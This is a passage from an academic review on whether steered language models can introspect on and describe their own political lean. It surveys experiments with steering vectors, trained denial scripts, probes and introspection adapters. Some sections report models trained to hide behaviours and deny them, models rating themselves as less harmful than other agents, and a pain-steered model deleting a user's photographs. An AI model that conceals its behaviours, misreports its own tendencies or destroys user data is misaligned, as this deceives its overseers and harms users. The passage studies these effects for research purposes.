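### Tests on fourteen models

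Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, extended the comparison to 14 open models. The introspection score was the shift in log-odds on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" It averaged 0.013, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.16, but individual models showed large effects in opposite directions, from 4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one.

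That interval is too narrow to support a claim about models in general. Given how far apart the most extreme scores are, an interval that treated each model as one observation would extend at least a full logit on either side of the average. The data are consistent with models that differ greatly, and don't rule out an advantage for detection in a typical model.

Sridharan's second test closely resembles the one suggested in the discussion of Morris and Plunkett's post. Sridharan asked the model whether it detected a thought about, for example, oceans, while injecting either "oceans" or a very different concept such as "masquerades". No model answered "yes" significantly more readily when the injected concept matched the one in the question. This is stronger evidence against access to content than the average score, because both conditions use the same question and so start from the same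 log-odds. The test covered seven depths, and if the analysis combined them, an effect at one depth could still have been missed.

Sridharan reversed the questions to test whether the injections simply biased models towards "yes". The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and the factual questions became ones such as "Is the Earth round?" A "yes" bias should make a model even surer that the Earth is round, but in several models the injection pushed this answer towards "no". Individual models gave erratic results, but there was a clearer pattern across questions. The more strongly a model favoured either answer beforehand, the more the injection weakened that preference. Sridharan concludes that injections make models less certain, and that the active vector then supplies the name of the concept.

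If this is right, the introspection score also has a problem. Suppose an injection halves every log-odds value. A detection question that starts at −4 rises by 2, and a factual question that starts at −10 rises by 5. A model with no introspection would then score 2 − 5 = −3, and a model with a real detection effect of 3 would score zero. A fair comparison needs factual questions with about the same starting log-odds as the detection question.

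Loss of certainty could be especially misleading in politics. Most models score left of centre, so a model forced to choose between "left" and "right" will probably favour "left". Any disturbance that weakens this preference shifts the answer towards "right", even if the vector has nothing to do with politics. A rightward push that makes the model choose "right" more often is therefore weak evidence unless a random vector of the same size doesn't have the same effect. A leftward push that strengthens the preference for "left" is stronger evidence, because loss of certainty would weaken that preference.

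Pearson-Vogel replied to Sridharan that the experiment had left the vector on while the model answered. This adds noise to the model's choice between "yes" and "no", and the vector can directly make the concept's name more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had switched the vector off before asking the question in their own study. Pearson-Vogel argued that when a model identifies the concept under those conditions, the only plausible explanation is introspection on the stored results of earlier computation.

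The first part of the reply is a good objection to Sridharan's account of naming. It does less to explain the results from Llama 3.1 8B, where the shift towards "yes" appeared even though the vector was active over only one sentence. Switching the vector off does not erase its effects, however. Lederman and Mahowald point out that information about the concept may persist without the model recognizing it as information about itself. The stored trace of "bread" might work like an earlier mention of bread, making "bread" a natural choice from a list. Political experiments should still switch the vector off before the question, because that removes its most direct path to the answer. When Ferrara left a "pain" vector on at a high dose, the reports became "steered prose" that named pain about as often as the model's other steered text did.

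### Answering by thinking about taxes

The argument so far assumes that a good self-description reports a state the speaker has looked up. Some philosophers deny that people usually state their opinions this way. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans pointed out that when people are asked whether they believe there will be a third world war, they consider the same evidence as if they were asked whether there will be one. On this view, the question about the mind is transparent to the question about the world, meaning that people answer the first by answering the second.

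Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), connects transparency with making up one's mind. A person asked whether they favour lower taxes weighs the reasons for and against, and commits to a position by answering. Someone who learned from a therapist that they favour lower taxes would know a fact about themselves, but wouldn't be speaking for themselves in the same way.

Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), treats the process as a rule: if p is true, believe that you believe p. A person can follow the rule only after concluding that p is true, and by then they believe it. The rule therefore gives them a true belief about themselves without inspecting their mind, even though it looks like a bad inference because many things are true that nobody believes.

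A steered model might answer "Do you favour lower taxes?" in a similar way. The vector makes the model give more weight to lost investment and less to public services, so it concludes that lower taxes would be better and says it favours them. It hasn't monitored an internal state, so the answer fails Lindsey's metacognitive condition, but on the transparency account, most people's statements of political opinion would fail it too. The answer still depends on the lean, because it comes from the same judgement that produces the model's other answers on taxes. The answer expresses a view, at least while the vector is active.

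Privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense wouldn't distinguish this case from causal bypassing. Before the steered model has written anything, an unsteered copy with the same transcript has no information about which way the vector points. The steered model would therefore outperform that copy whether it judged the merits of lower taxes or the vector merely made the words "I favour lower taxes" more likely.

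A better test asks the model one question about the world and one about itself, such as "Would lower taxes be good for the country?" and "Do you favour lower taxes?" If the model answers the second by considering the first, both answers should shift together at every dose. If the vector changes only the second answer, it is acting on the model's self-description. Based on Moran's account, the test could also give the model a reason to oppose the tax cut, such as evidence that it would close hospitals. If the model is expressing a judgement, a strong enough reason should weaken its answers to both questions. There is no particular reason to expect this if the vector only makes certain words more likely.

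Steering can affect a model's self-description and its behaviour differently. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four models with vectors from several sources. They measured self-description with two questionnaires and behaviour with two games in which the player chooses how far to pursue a reward at the risk of losing it. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people, or from broad personality profiles, clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the game choices in none of 40. Vectors made from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations and self-description only weakly.

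The researchers then removed 12 directions linked to shortcuts such as task wording, quantities and agreement with questionnaire items. The vectors kept about 65% of their effect on self-description, so wording explains part of the effect but probably not all of it, although the researchers may have missed some shortcuts. They also combined two vectors to make a model report more appetite for risk while taking less risk, or the other way round. This worked 69 to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

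This result seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, whose vector came from training on choices and did change what the model said about itself. A likely reason for the difference is that their training covered many kinds of scenario. Kocielnik and colleagues' choice-based vectors kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched from one game to the other, so they hardly captured a general attitude to risk.

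If politics works the same way, a vector made from statements such as "I am a proud conservative" might change a model's description of itself without changing its judgements on policy. In that case, the transparency account would not justify the self-description, because the model would have no new view to express. A vector made from answers on many policies would be more likely to change both the self-description and the judgements.

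"Are you left or right?" is harder to answer just by thinking about the world. A committed partisan may well answer it by considering which side is correct about how to run a country. But someone who supports lower taxes, open borders and strict gun laws can be sure of each view and still not know which label fits. They have to compare their opinions with what "left" and "right" mean in a particular country. Others can make that comparison just as well, so the speaker's special authority over their own opinions doesn't extend to the label.

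The extra step can also go wrong even when every opinion is sincere, for example if steering has shifted the model's standard for "moderate", as it seemed to do to Llama-2 in Zhang's study. The classification ends in a single word, and a vector that makes one word more likely than another could have its largest effect there.

The transparency account therefore supports "I favour lower taxes" better than "I lean conservative". Researchers can use this difference by raising the dose from zero and asking for both kinds of answer in separate conversations. If the label follows from the model's views, it should change only after enough policy answers have changed to justify it. If the model starts calling itself conservative at a dose that doesn't change its policy answers, the vector probably produced the word directly.

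## The view that self-description is a learned script

A model steered to the right might argue against higher taxes but, when asked where it stands, reply that as an AI it has no political views. On the script view, training has taught the model to give this stock answer to a familiar question, so its self-description can stay the same even when the lean of its arguments changes. The view can also explain some cases where the self-description changes, because a steering vector can suppress the stock answer and leave another learned answer in its place.

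### What developers train assistants to say

Anthropic has published some of the character traits it wrote for training Claude. These include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree. Anthropic rewards the model for responses that reflect the traits it has chosen, according to its *Election safeguards update*. This training targets Claude's answers on policy as much as its description of itself, and a steering vector could undo the training's effect on one but not the other.

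ChatGPT's denial is more explicit. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, which reported that denial, also compared the answers ChatGPT gave to different users. The researchers told it a Republican's or a Democrat's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers for a Democrat and for a user who had stated no views were the most alike in wording. Eight questions and a count of shared words are weak evidence of slant, but the result is consistent with questionnaire results that place ChatGPT on the left.

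Whether an assistant stays neutral depends heavily on how someone asks. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that users could easily bypass most chatbots' guardrails against politicization. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were exceptions and repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. But when Törnberg and Schimmel gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Political Compass Test through a developer interface, it answered enough questions to be placed clearly on the left, close to two of OpenAI's models. Companies have since released newer models, but the contrast is a reason for caution about treating one refusal as a model's consistent response.

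The best-studied script of this kind concerns consciousness, not politics. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured how often 115 models denied having preferences or experiences. It argues that training a model to deny preferences it shows in its behaviour makes its reports about its own states unreliable. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It put the same questions to one model at many points in its training and concludes that the denial is a response to a class of questions and doesn't extend beyond what the training covered.

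If political denials work the same way, "Where do you stand politically?" is probably a clear case of a question the script covers. The script may not cover "Would a Republican or a Democrat be happier with your answers on tax?", although a model could answer that question by rereading what it wrote.

### A shift behind the denial

A denial can hide a change that a researcher could still measure. Suppose the model chooses among three replies with logits of 8, 3 and 1. The probability of each reply is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all three replies. Now suppose a rightward push adds 2 to the logit for "conservative" and subtracts 2 from the logit for "liberal".

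| Reply | Logit before | Chance before | Logit after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no political views" | 8 | 99.2% | 8 | 99.2% |
| "I lean liberal" | 3 | 0.67% | 1 | 0.09% |
| "I lean conservative" | 1 | 0.09% | 3 | 0.67% |

Someone reading the replies would see a denial about 99 times in 100, both before and after steering. But the odds of "liberal" against "conservative" shift from about 7 to 1 in favour to 7 to 1 against. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities should therefore compare the two partisan replies with each other, as well as counting denials. This comparison doesn't explain the shift, since a vector that only favours the word "conservative" would produce the same numbers.

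The model can also stop following the script for reasons unrelated to politics. If a random vector lowered the logit for the denial from 8 to 2 and left the other logits unchanged, the model would call itself liberal about two-thirds of the time.

Something like this may have happened in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). One version of a language model was fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to like sports teams from the American South, and another to like teams from the coasts. The two versions were expected to pick up the politics of their regions. Instead, they behaved much alike, and both differed from the original model on many political questions. One explanation the paper offers is that they had learned to express opinions in general, because the training answers were all opinionated and the original model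 denied having personal beliefs. The fine-tuned models were also less coherent, so some of their apparent politics may have been noise.

When a steered model stops denying that it has a political lean and calls itself liberal, steering may have removed the denial without creating a lean. Sham trials alone can't show this, because the model still denies having a lean in them. The researcher also needs to test random vectors strong enough to stop the denial.

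### Balanced in tone

Some assistants describe themselves as balanced or centrist instead of denying that they have views. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models stayed close to their left-libertarian default when given a centrist role. Two measures show what the role changed. One is the share of propositions on which the model's preferred answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The other is the share of answers that pointed towards the libertarian left. A model that ignored the propositions would score 50% on both.

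In the largest Gemma model, the centrist role made answers milder but mostly left them on the same side. Strong answers fell from 61% to 21% on economic propositions and from 57% to 26% on social ones. The share of answers pointing to the libertarian left fell only from 71% to 64% on economic propositions and rose from 70% to 71% on social ones.

These models can probably follow a political role. On an economic scale from −10 to 10, Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 by default to 6.94 as a supporter of free markets and −7.42 as a Marxist. A better explanation than inability may be that the models associate centrism with mild wording. But the zero point of the Political Compass isn't the position of an average voter. The study notes that the political centre varies between countries and that the test has barely changed since 2001. Some real centrists might also give left-libertarian answers to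 many of its propositions.

A model that says "I try to be balanced" could be describing its tone accurately but its positions misleadingly. When a steered model describes itself that way, the researcher should score the strength and the direction of its policy answers separately. An average near zero doesn't prove balance. The smallest Gemma model averaged near zero because its answers leaned in no consistent direction.

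### Who the model thinks is asking

Models adapt their political answers to the person asking, whereas a fixed script would give everyone the same answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker with the line "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share of questions on which their six models sided with Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it by only 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure of the distance between the models' answers and the public's, the rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one.

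There was less room to move left, but Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, that the models already assume the asker leans left. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker had no introduction, 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one.

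The 75% figure might also arise because a left-leaning model attributes its own preferred answer to an asker it knows nothing about. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence that models adapt to the asker, because they calculated each shift from the default score. Even if the default and final scores were unrelated and varied equally, the shift would correlate with the default at about 0.7. The size of the change after one short introduction is much better evidence.

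These were policy questions, so the result doesn't show how far a model's description of its own politics would move. But a researcher who wrote "As a Republican, I'd like to know where you stand" might get "I lean conservative" without a steering vector. Even a neutral question implies an asker, probably a researcher. The experiment should therefore use identical wording in steered and sham trials and repeat the comparison with several kinds of asker. Saying that the asker studies AI at a university is probably safe, since that introduction changed each model's share by no more than five points.

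Matched wording doesn't remove the problem if the vector changes how the model represents the asker. Tam suggested that the partisan direction represents the user's politics. If so, a rightward push could make the model treat the asker as a conservative, and "I lean conservative" would be accommodation, an attempt to agree with that person. A researcher can check this with Törnberg and Schimmel's question, by asking the steered model which answer the asker wants to hear. If the vector shifts this prediction but the self-description doesn't change when the researcher states the asker's politics, accommodation explains little of the vector's effect. If stating the asker's politics cancels the effect, accommodation may explain most of it.

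### A description that fits any assistant

A model might also describe itself using what it learned in training about AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including giving in to pressure from users, discrimination, lying and misuse of tools, but they did not test political lean.

In the evaluation of giving in to pressure, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates. A high correlation between predictions and behaviour would mean that the model knew in which subjects it was most likely to give in. They also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The average correlations across all the evaluations and models were:

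| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 |

When the test items were shown, the small gap between the two kinds of question could easily be due to chance. What other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at +0.35, better than its own answers did. The largest models showed no clear advantage in describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that self-descriptions mostly express a theory of AI assistants, with a bias in the model's favour. On a scale from 0 to 1, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A claim to have no political views could be flattering in the same way.

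The figure of +0.04 is close to zero partly because the models denied the behaviour almost uniformly on two of the evaluations, and a model that predicts the same rate in every situation scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject. The test also measures whether a model can predict when it does something more or less often, not how it compares overall with other models. The political equivalent would be asking a model on which issues it is furthest to the left. A model could get that wrong and still correctly describe itself as left-leaning overall.

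A theory of AI assistants can't by itself explain a self-description that follows the steering vector, because the facts about assistants are the same in every trial. But the vector might change what the model says about assistants. The researcher can test for this by asking the steered model where AI assistants in general stand politically. If that answer moves right as much as the self-description, the change isn't specific to the model. The general question might also avoid triggering the script. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, questions about any named model produced uniform denials, while questions about agents in general still produced varied and partly accurate predictions.

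### Whether the script hides access or replaces it

When a steered model repeats that it has no views, it may have usable information about its altered state but a habit of not reporting it, or it may have no such information. One way to investigate is to train models to report changes in their state and test whether they can.

Hahami and colleagues trained small Llama models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injected vector. Averaged over layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6%, about the level of guessing, to 60.6% in the 1-billion-parameter model, and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8-billion one. The larger model could already do the task well at its best settings before training, so training seems to have extended an existing ability. The smaller model had never exceeded 15.4% before training, so training may have created the ability.

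The researchers also report that the smaller model improved on a task it hadn't trained for, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%, so the average is weak evidence of a general skill, though accuracy reached 100% at the best settings.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) report much larger gains in *Steering Awareness*. They trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and gave no false alarms. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

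Their analysis of Gemma 2 9B suggests something between hidden access and no access. A simple formula predicted how an injected vector would change the activations by the last layer, and a similar formula worked almost as well for the model before the training. But when they injected the change predicted for the earlier model into the trained one, it did not trigger a report. Information about the injection apparently reached the last layer of the earlier model in a form the model didn't use in its answers. Removing a denial wouldn't help such a model much. It would help more in Gemma 3 27B, where Macar and colleagues greatly increased detection by removing the direction behind refusals, so the answer probably differs between models.

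A model trained this way may not detect a political vector. Detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched the kind used in training. The detection rate was 91% for vectors computed by logistic regression (Tam's method), 64% for ridge regression (Kim and colleagues' method), and 1% for the main pattern of variation in the activations. These vectors all stood for single concepts, and a vector for the difference between conservative and liberal answers might match none of the training examples. When the conversation had already brought up a different concept, the model named the injected one only 70% of the time, so a steered model might describe itself less accurately after a long discussion of socialism.

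Being able to report steering did not help models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. A politically steered model might likewise report being steered to the right and still argue against taxes. The training also damaged some models. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, so a researcher testing the trained version is hardly studying the original model.

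Models' reports of their longer-lasting tendencies are more relevant to political lean. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to behave in one known way, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe what it has learned. They tested the adapter on 56 other models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess them. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of these models. Some of the hidden behaviours were political, such as opposing AI regulation and subtly promoting Russia's interests.

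Those 56 models had learned to deny their behaviour, so this is good evidence that a model can deny a behaviour while information about it remains recoverable. The adapter did worse on behaviours that were already in the model when the adapter's training began. It described two of those in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. An adapter may therefore be better at reporting a newly added political lean than one the model already had.

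The adapter can also misreport. Later tests, presented in August 2026, supplied the opening words of its reply. A misleading opening nearly eliminated correct descriptions. Even a neutral one led the original model, with or without the adapter, to claim a behaviour that nobody had given it, so the weakness isn't peculiar to trained reporters. A political experiment that supplies an opening such as "My political bias is" would risk the same error, because the only natural way to finish the sentence is to name a bias.

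A deeper problem is that the success of any trained reporter would not show that the model could have reported its lean before that training. A probe can read a model's lean even if the model makes no use of that information, and an adapter may do much the same and put the result into a sentence. Its success would show only that the model contained the information.

### Models with a trained lean

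Fine-tuning can give a model a known political lean without a steering vector. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with right-leaning or left-leaning answers. They kept parties, politicians and partisan vocabulary out of the data. The models still shifted in the matching direction on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.186 to the right with the right-leaning answers and 0.168 to the left with the left-leaning ones. Training models to express a taste for country music or for pop and hip-hop had similar effects. The economics data moved Gemma 3 12B less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

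Such models would be useful for studying self-description because no vector is active during the reply and the training never taught them to write "I am a conservative". If the model trained on free-market economics called itself a conservative, it would have connected the label with its new views in some way. Training could still have made the word more likely, as Wang and colleagues' work on attitudes to risk showed, but the data would not have supplied it.

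Graham and colleagues' main evaluations score what the models say about issues and other subjects, not how they describe their own politics. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, came closer to testing self-description. They measured how fine-tuning had changed the safety of 213 publicly available models, often as a side effect, and trained adapters to describe the changes. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. Researchers could do the same with unintended political shifts, but they would again be testing a model that had been trained to report such changes.

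A simpler experiment is to ask Graham and colleagues' models directly about their politics. If the right-trained and left-trained versions both kept denying that they had political views, the script would have persisted even though their other answers had changed. If both stopped denying it and gave themselves the same label, they might only have learned to voice opinions, as in the sports experiment. Opposite labels would be hard to attribute to a fixed script. Graham and colleagues also trained a version on balanced economics answers, which would be a useful comparison, though it ended up somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1.

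Asking the models trained by Graham and colleagues "Are you on the left or the right?" would partly measure a preference for the word, so the question about politics should be put in other terms. When asked questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork in the road, the original model chose "right" 45% of the time, the right-trained versions 47 to 49%, and the left-trained versions 36 to 38%. The fork-in-the-road question should be kept as a control.

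## What the internal state adds beyond the text

Two comparisons can help decide between the four views. First, a researcher can compare the model's self-description with what its own text already reveals. If the self-description adds nothing, self-reading is enough to explain it. Second, the researcher can compare the steered model's answer about its own politics with its answers about other people and other properties. If steering the model to the right makes it call the user and a newspaper conservative as well as itself, its answer about itself is poor evidence of self-knowledge. The studies that come closest to making both comparisons are about feelings, not politics.

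### Injecting pain while a model works

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, made the vector that Ferrara used to study reports of pain. They wrote sentences about five kinds of pain, including injury, grief and humiliation, and control sentences about things that share some property with pain, such as fear, anger and the feel of a weighted blanket. They subtracted the average activations on the control sentences from those on the pain sentences, then removed the main ways the controls vary. The resulting vector is probably more specific than most political vectors, which contrast only two sets of text.

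Ferrara added this vector to Llama 3.1 8B, to Qwen2.5 7B, and to a version of Qwen that Tagliabue and colleagues had fine-tuned to stop denying feelings. The models did 120 neutral tasks with the vector active at every token they read and wrote. In a new turn, Ferrara asked what had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. Ferrara worded the question three ways, one of which just asked how the model felt. The vector's strength ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 times the normal size of the activations. Counting the runs with sadness, fear and random vectors, the three models gave 52,920 reports.

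### What each control excludes

Most of Ferrara's controls would work equally well for a political vector.

| Condition | Where the vector is active | What the model judges | What the condition helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | Nowhere | Itself | A habit of reporting changes |
| Disruption-matched random | Task and answer (a random vector) | Itself | Noticing any disturbance |
| Text-only | Nowhere | Itself, after seeing its own steered answer | Inferring the state from its words |
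| Sustained | Task, answer, question and report | Itself | Silence only because the vector is off |
| External | Question and judgement | A neutral passage, presented as someone else's | A vector that changes every judgement |
| Reader | Nowhere | The steered answer, presented as someone else's | Mistaking a refusal to self-describe for uninformative text |

In the main test, Ferrara ran each transcript through the model twice. One run re-applied the vector over the task and the answer, and the text-only run did not. Neither run applied a vector to the question or the report. The words were identical, so any difference between the two reports had to come from the activations. Ferrara used this comparison to meet Singh and colleagues' requirement that a test of introspection exclude cues in the text.

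The random vectors needed more care. Researchers usually give a random vector the same length as the real one, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which set out the framework for these tests, argues that this makes the control too weak. A random direction usually disturbs the model less than a meaningful one of equal length. A model that noticed only disturbance could then seem to recognize pain. Ferrara instead matched the vectors by their effect on the model's probabilities for the next token. If P and Q are those probabilities without and with the vector, and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

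JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible tokens, and the result is zero if the vector changes nothing. Ferrara rescaled each random vector until its average divergence was within 3% of the pain vector's. The rescaled vectors were between 0.94 and 1.31 times as long as the pain vector, so the correction was modest, though it could be larger for a political vector. Ferrara matched the sadness and fear vectors to the pain vector only in length, which makes comparisons between emotions less reliable.

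### Almost no reports of pain

The models never named the injected pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In the other combination, Llama named it on 4 of 120 trials with the vector re-applied and on 3 with the text alone.

Ferrara then counted the trials on which only the report made with the vector re-applied was correct. Of the 108 conditions for pain, sadness and fear, 106 had no such trial and the other two had one each. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in 120 trials is (1 − p)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.5%. Ferrara can therefore say with 95% confidence that the excess over the text is below about 2.5 percentage points in each of the 106 conditions. The total, 2 in 12,960 paired trials, is more persuasive than any of these separate limits, even though the conditions reuse the same tasks.

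The internal state appeared to help with detection in only one of the 108 conditions. At the highest dose and under one wording, Llama reported a change on 8 of 120 trials where it reported none from the text alone, and the reverse never happened. It didn't name the emotion, much like the models that Lederman and Mahowald tested. With so many conditions, this one result could be chance.

The larger Qwen2.5 32B, without the fine-tuning, didn't report the pain either. In all 17,640 of its reports, including those on sadness and fear, it answered that nothing had changed. The script view predicts such a fixed answer, but removing the trained denial didn't make the reports accurate. Under one wording, the fine-tuned 7B model switched to another stock answer, reporting a pattern without emotional character on 90 to 96% of trials, including sham trials. Training a model to stop claiming political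 neutrality might likewise produce a new default answer instead of an accurate report.

A fixed answer can hide smaller changes, so Ferrara also examined the probabilities of eleven lettered options. If a state's content reached the answer, re-applying its vector should raise the probability of the matching option more than the others. At the highest dose, this happened in Qwen for joy, calm, the ocean and music. It didn't happen for pain or sadness at any dose, or for anything in Llama. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* similarly reports that Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but with less confidence after an intervention.

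Other tests would have looked like strong successes without the text-only control. When Ferrara asked Llama to choose between an injected topic and an alternative, such as the ocean or bread, it chose correctly on 88 to 97% of trials at the two higher doses. It did just as well when given only the text of its steered answers, because those answers were about the injected topic. A model that has just written a conservative paragraph on taxes could likewise choose correctly between "left" and "right" from that text alone.

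### The information was there

A probe reading the activations just before the report could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. With only the altered text, accuracy was 58 to 77%. The activations therefore contained far more information about the vector than the words did, but a probe can succeed even if the model has no state it could report.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector over one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify the sentence from activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An untrained network has no self-knowledge, so the probe's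 above-chance accuracy there shows only that a trace of the vector survives in the activations.

Failure to report an injection at one layer is also weak evidence about a model's general ability. The fully trained OLMo identified the sentence on 89.6% of trials when the injection was at the first layer, but on only 37.7% when it was at layer 6. Ferrara used layer 16 in the smaller models' main tests and later tried an early and a late layer in two of them, but they still did not report pain. Early injections did shift choices between two labels towards sadness, joy and the ocean, perhaps because an early vector still carries the word it came from.

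Ferrara next trained small adapters so that the models would name the injected state. The training transcripts contained the model's ordinary, unsteered answer in every condition, so the text gave no clue to the state. The 7B and 8B models never named pain, sadness or fear before training, but afterward they named the state correctly every time on 40 tasks held back from training. The test could therefore detect an accurate report, and the activations contained enough information to produce one.

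However, the trained reporters didn't acquire a general ability to name states. Ferrara trained two of the models on six states and tested them on five others. With the wording from training, Llama named none of the new states and Qwen named them on at most 6% of trials. Qwen always labeled sadness "pain". Training had never rewarded the new labels, so the reporters may have been able to distinguish the new states but learned not to name them. A reporter trained on "conservative" and "liberal" might label a libertarian or nationalist vector as one or the other.

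Tang and colleagues trained models to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activity of a single neuron, and tested them on both natural and altered values. A model that succeeds only on natural values may be relying on something correlated with the signal, while success only on altered values suggests that it detects interference. A model trained to report its political lean should therefore recognize both an injected lean and one acquired through ordinary training, as in the models Graham and colleagues trained on economics answers.

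### Large effects on choices

The pain vector changed the model's behavior. Ferrara told Qwen2.5 32B to press one of two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photographs of their children, and the other turned on a desk lamp. Without a vector, the model never deleted the photographs. With the pain vector, the original model deleted them in 80% of trials and the fine-tuned model in 83%. With the sadness vector, the figures were 29% and 16%.

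The size of this effect depends on the set-up. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the original 32B model deleted the photographs as often when steered toward sadness as when steered toward pain. In an earlier version of the task, the button that deleted the user's files was described as relieving the model's pain. The pain-steered model chose that button on 67% of trials when its description came first, but on only 9% when it came second. The pain vector evidently disrupts choices in several ways, not all of them specific to pain.

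In this earlier version, Ferrara asked the models for reports after they had made their choices. The 32B model never named pain. The original 7B model named it after 5.8% of its harmful choices with the vector re-applied and after 15.2% when it had only the text, so restoring the state made accurate reports less common. Similarly, a model's represented and expressed political leans can both move while the lean it describes stays the same or moves the wrong way.

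"Pain" may have been the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain vector produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never words for physical pain, so a model reporting its state accurately might have chosen "sadness". This could explain some wrong labels, but the unmodified models mostly said that nothing had changed, and letting the smaller models describe themselves freely didn't help. The same problem would arise if a vector made from Republican tweets led a model to use more patriotic language and the researcher offered only "left" and "right" as labels.

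### Asking while the vector is on

In the main test, the vector was no longer directly affecting the model when it answered, so Ferrara also ran a test with the vector left on throughout the question and the report. At about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues used, the fine-tuned 7B model named pain in 1.9% of its reports, and the other four versions never did.

The lower dose is the better test because, at the highest dose, the vector affected whatever the models wrote, so their reports about themselves were no longer informative. At that dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. When asked about a neutral passage on a kitchen table, the pain-steered Qwen wrote, "If I'm alone, I'm worthless". Many replies also no longer followed the required format, and another model had to classify them.

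*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that a steering vector left on during the question can also change how the model interprets it. A model steered to the right might take "Where do you stand politically?" as a question about patriotism. Switching the vector off before the question avoids this.

Some results for sadness and fear were more positive. The five versions, two doses and two emotions gave 20 comparisons between a model's reports about itself and its judgements of the neutral passage. In six, the model named the injected emotion more often about itself, by 2 to 30 percentage points. The largest gap was for fear in the original Qwen2.5 7B, which named it in 37.2% of self-reports and 7.5% of judgements about the passage. In two comparisons, both for sadness, the model named the emotion more often about the passage.

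These six results are the best evidence in the study that a report can be about the model itself. But the model gave its self-report after writing an answer under steering, while the passage was an answer written without steering. An unsteered reader recognized fear in 62 to 78% of the fear-steered answers at the highest dose, so the model could have inferred its fear from its own words. Repeating the sustained test with a fixed, neutral answer in the transcript would remove that explanation.

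The reader condition also reveals a weakness in the text-only control: the answers often showed signs of pain, but the model rarely applied them to itself. The unsteered reader recognized pain in 15 to 79% of the pain-steered answers. When Ferrara presented the same answers to a model as its own and asked about its state, it named pain on only 5 of 1,800 trials.

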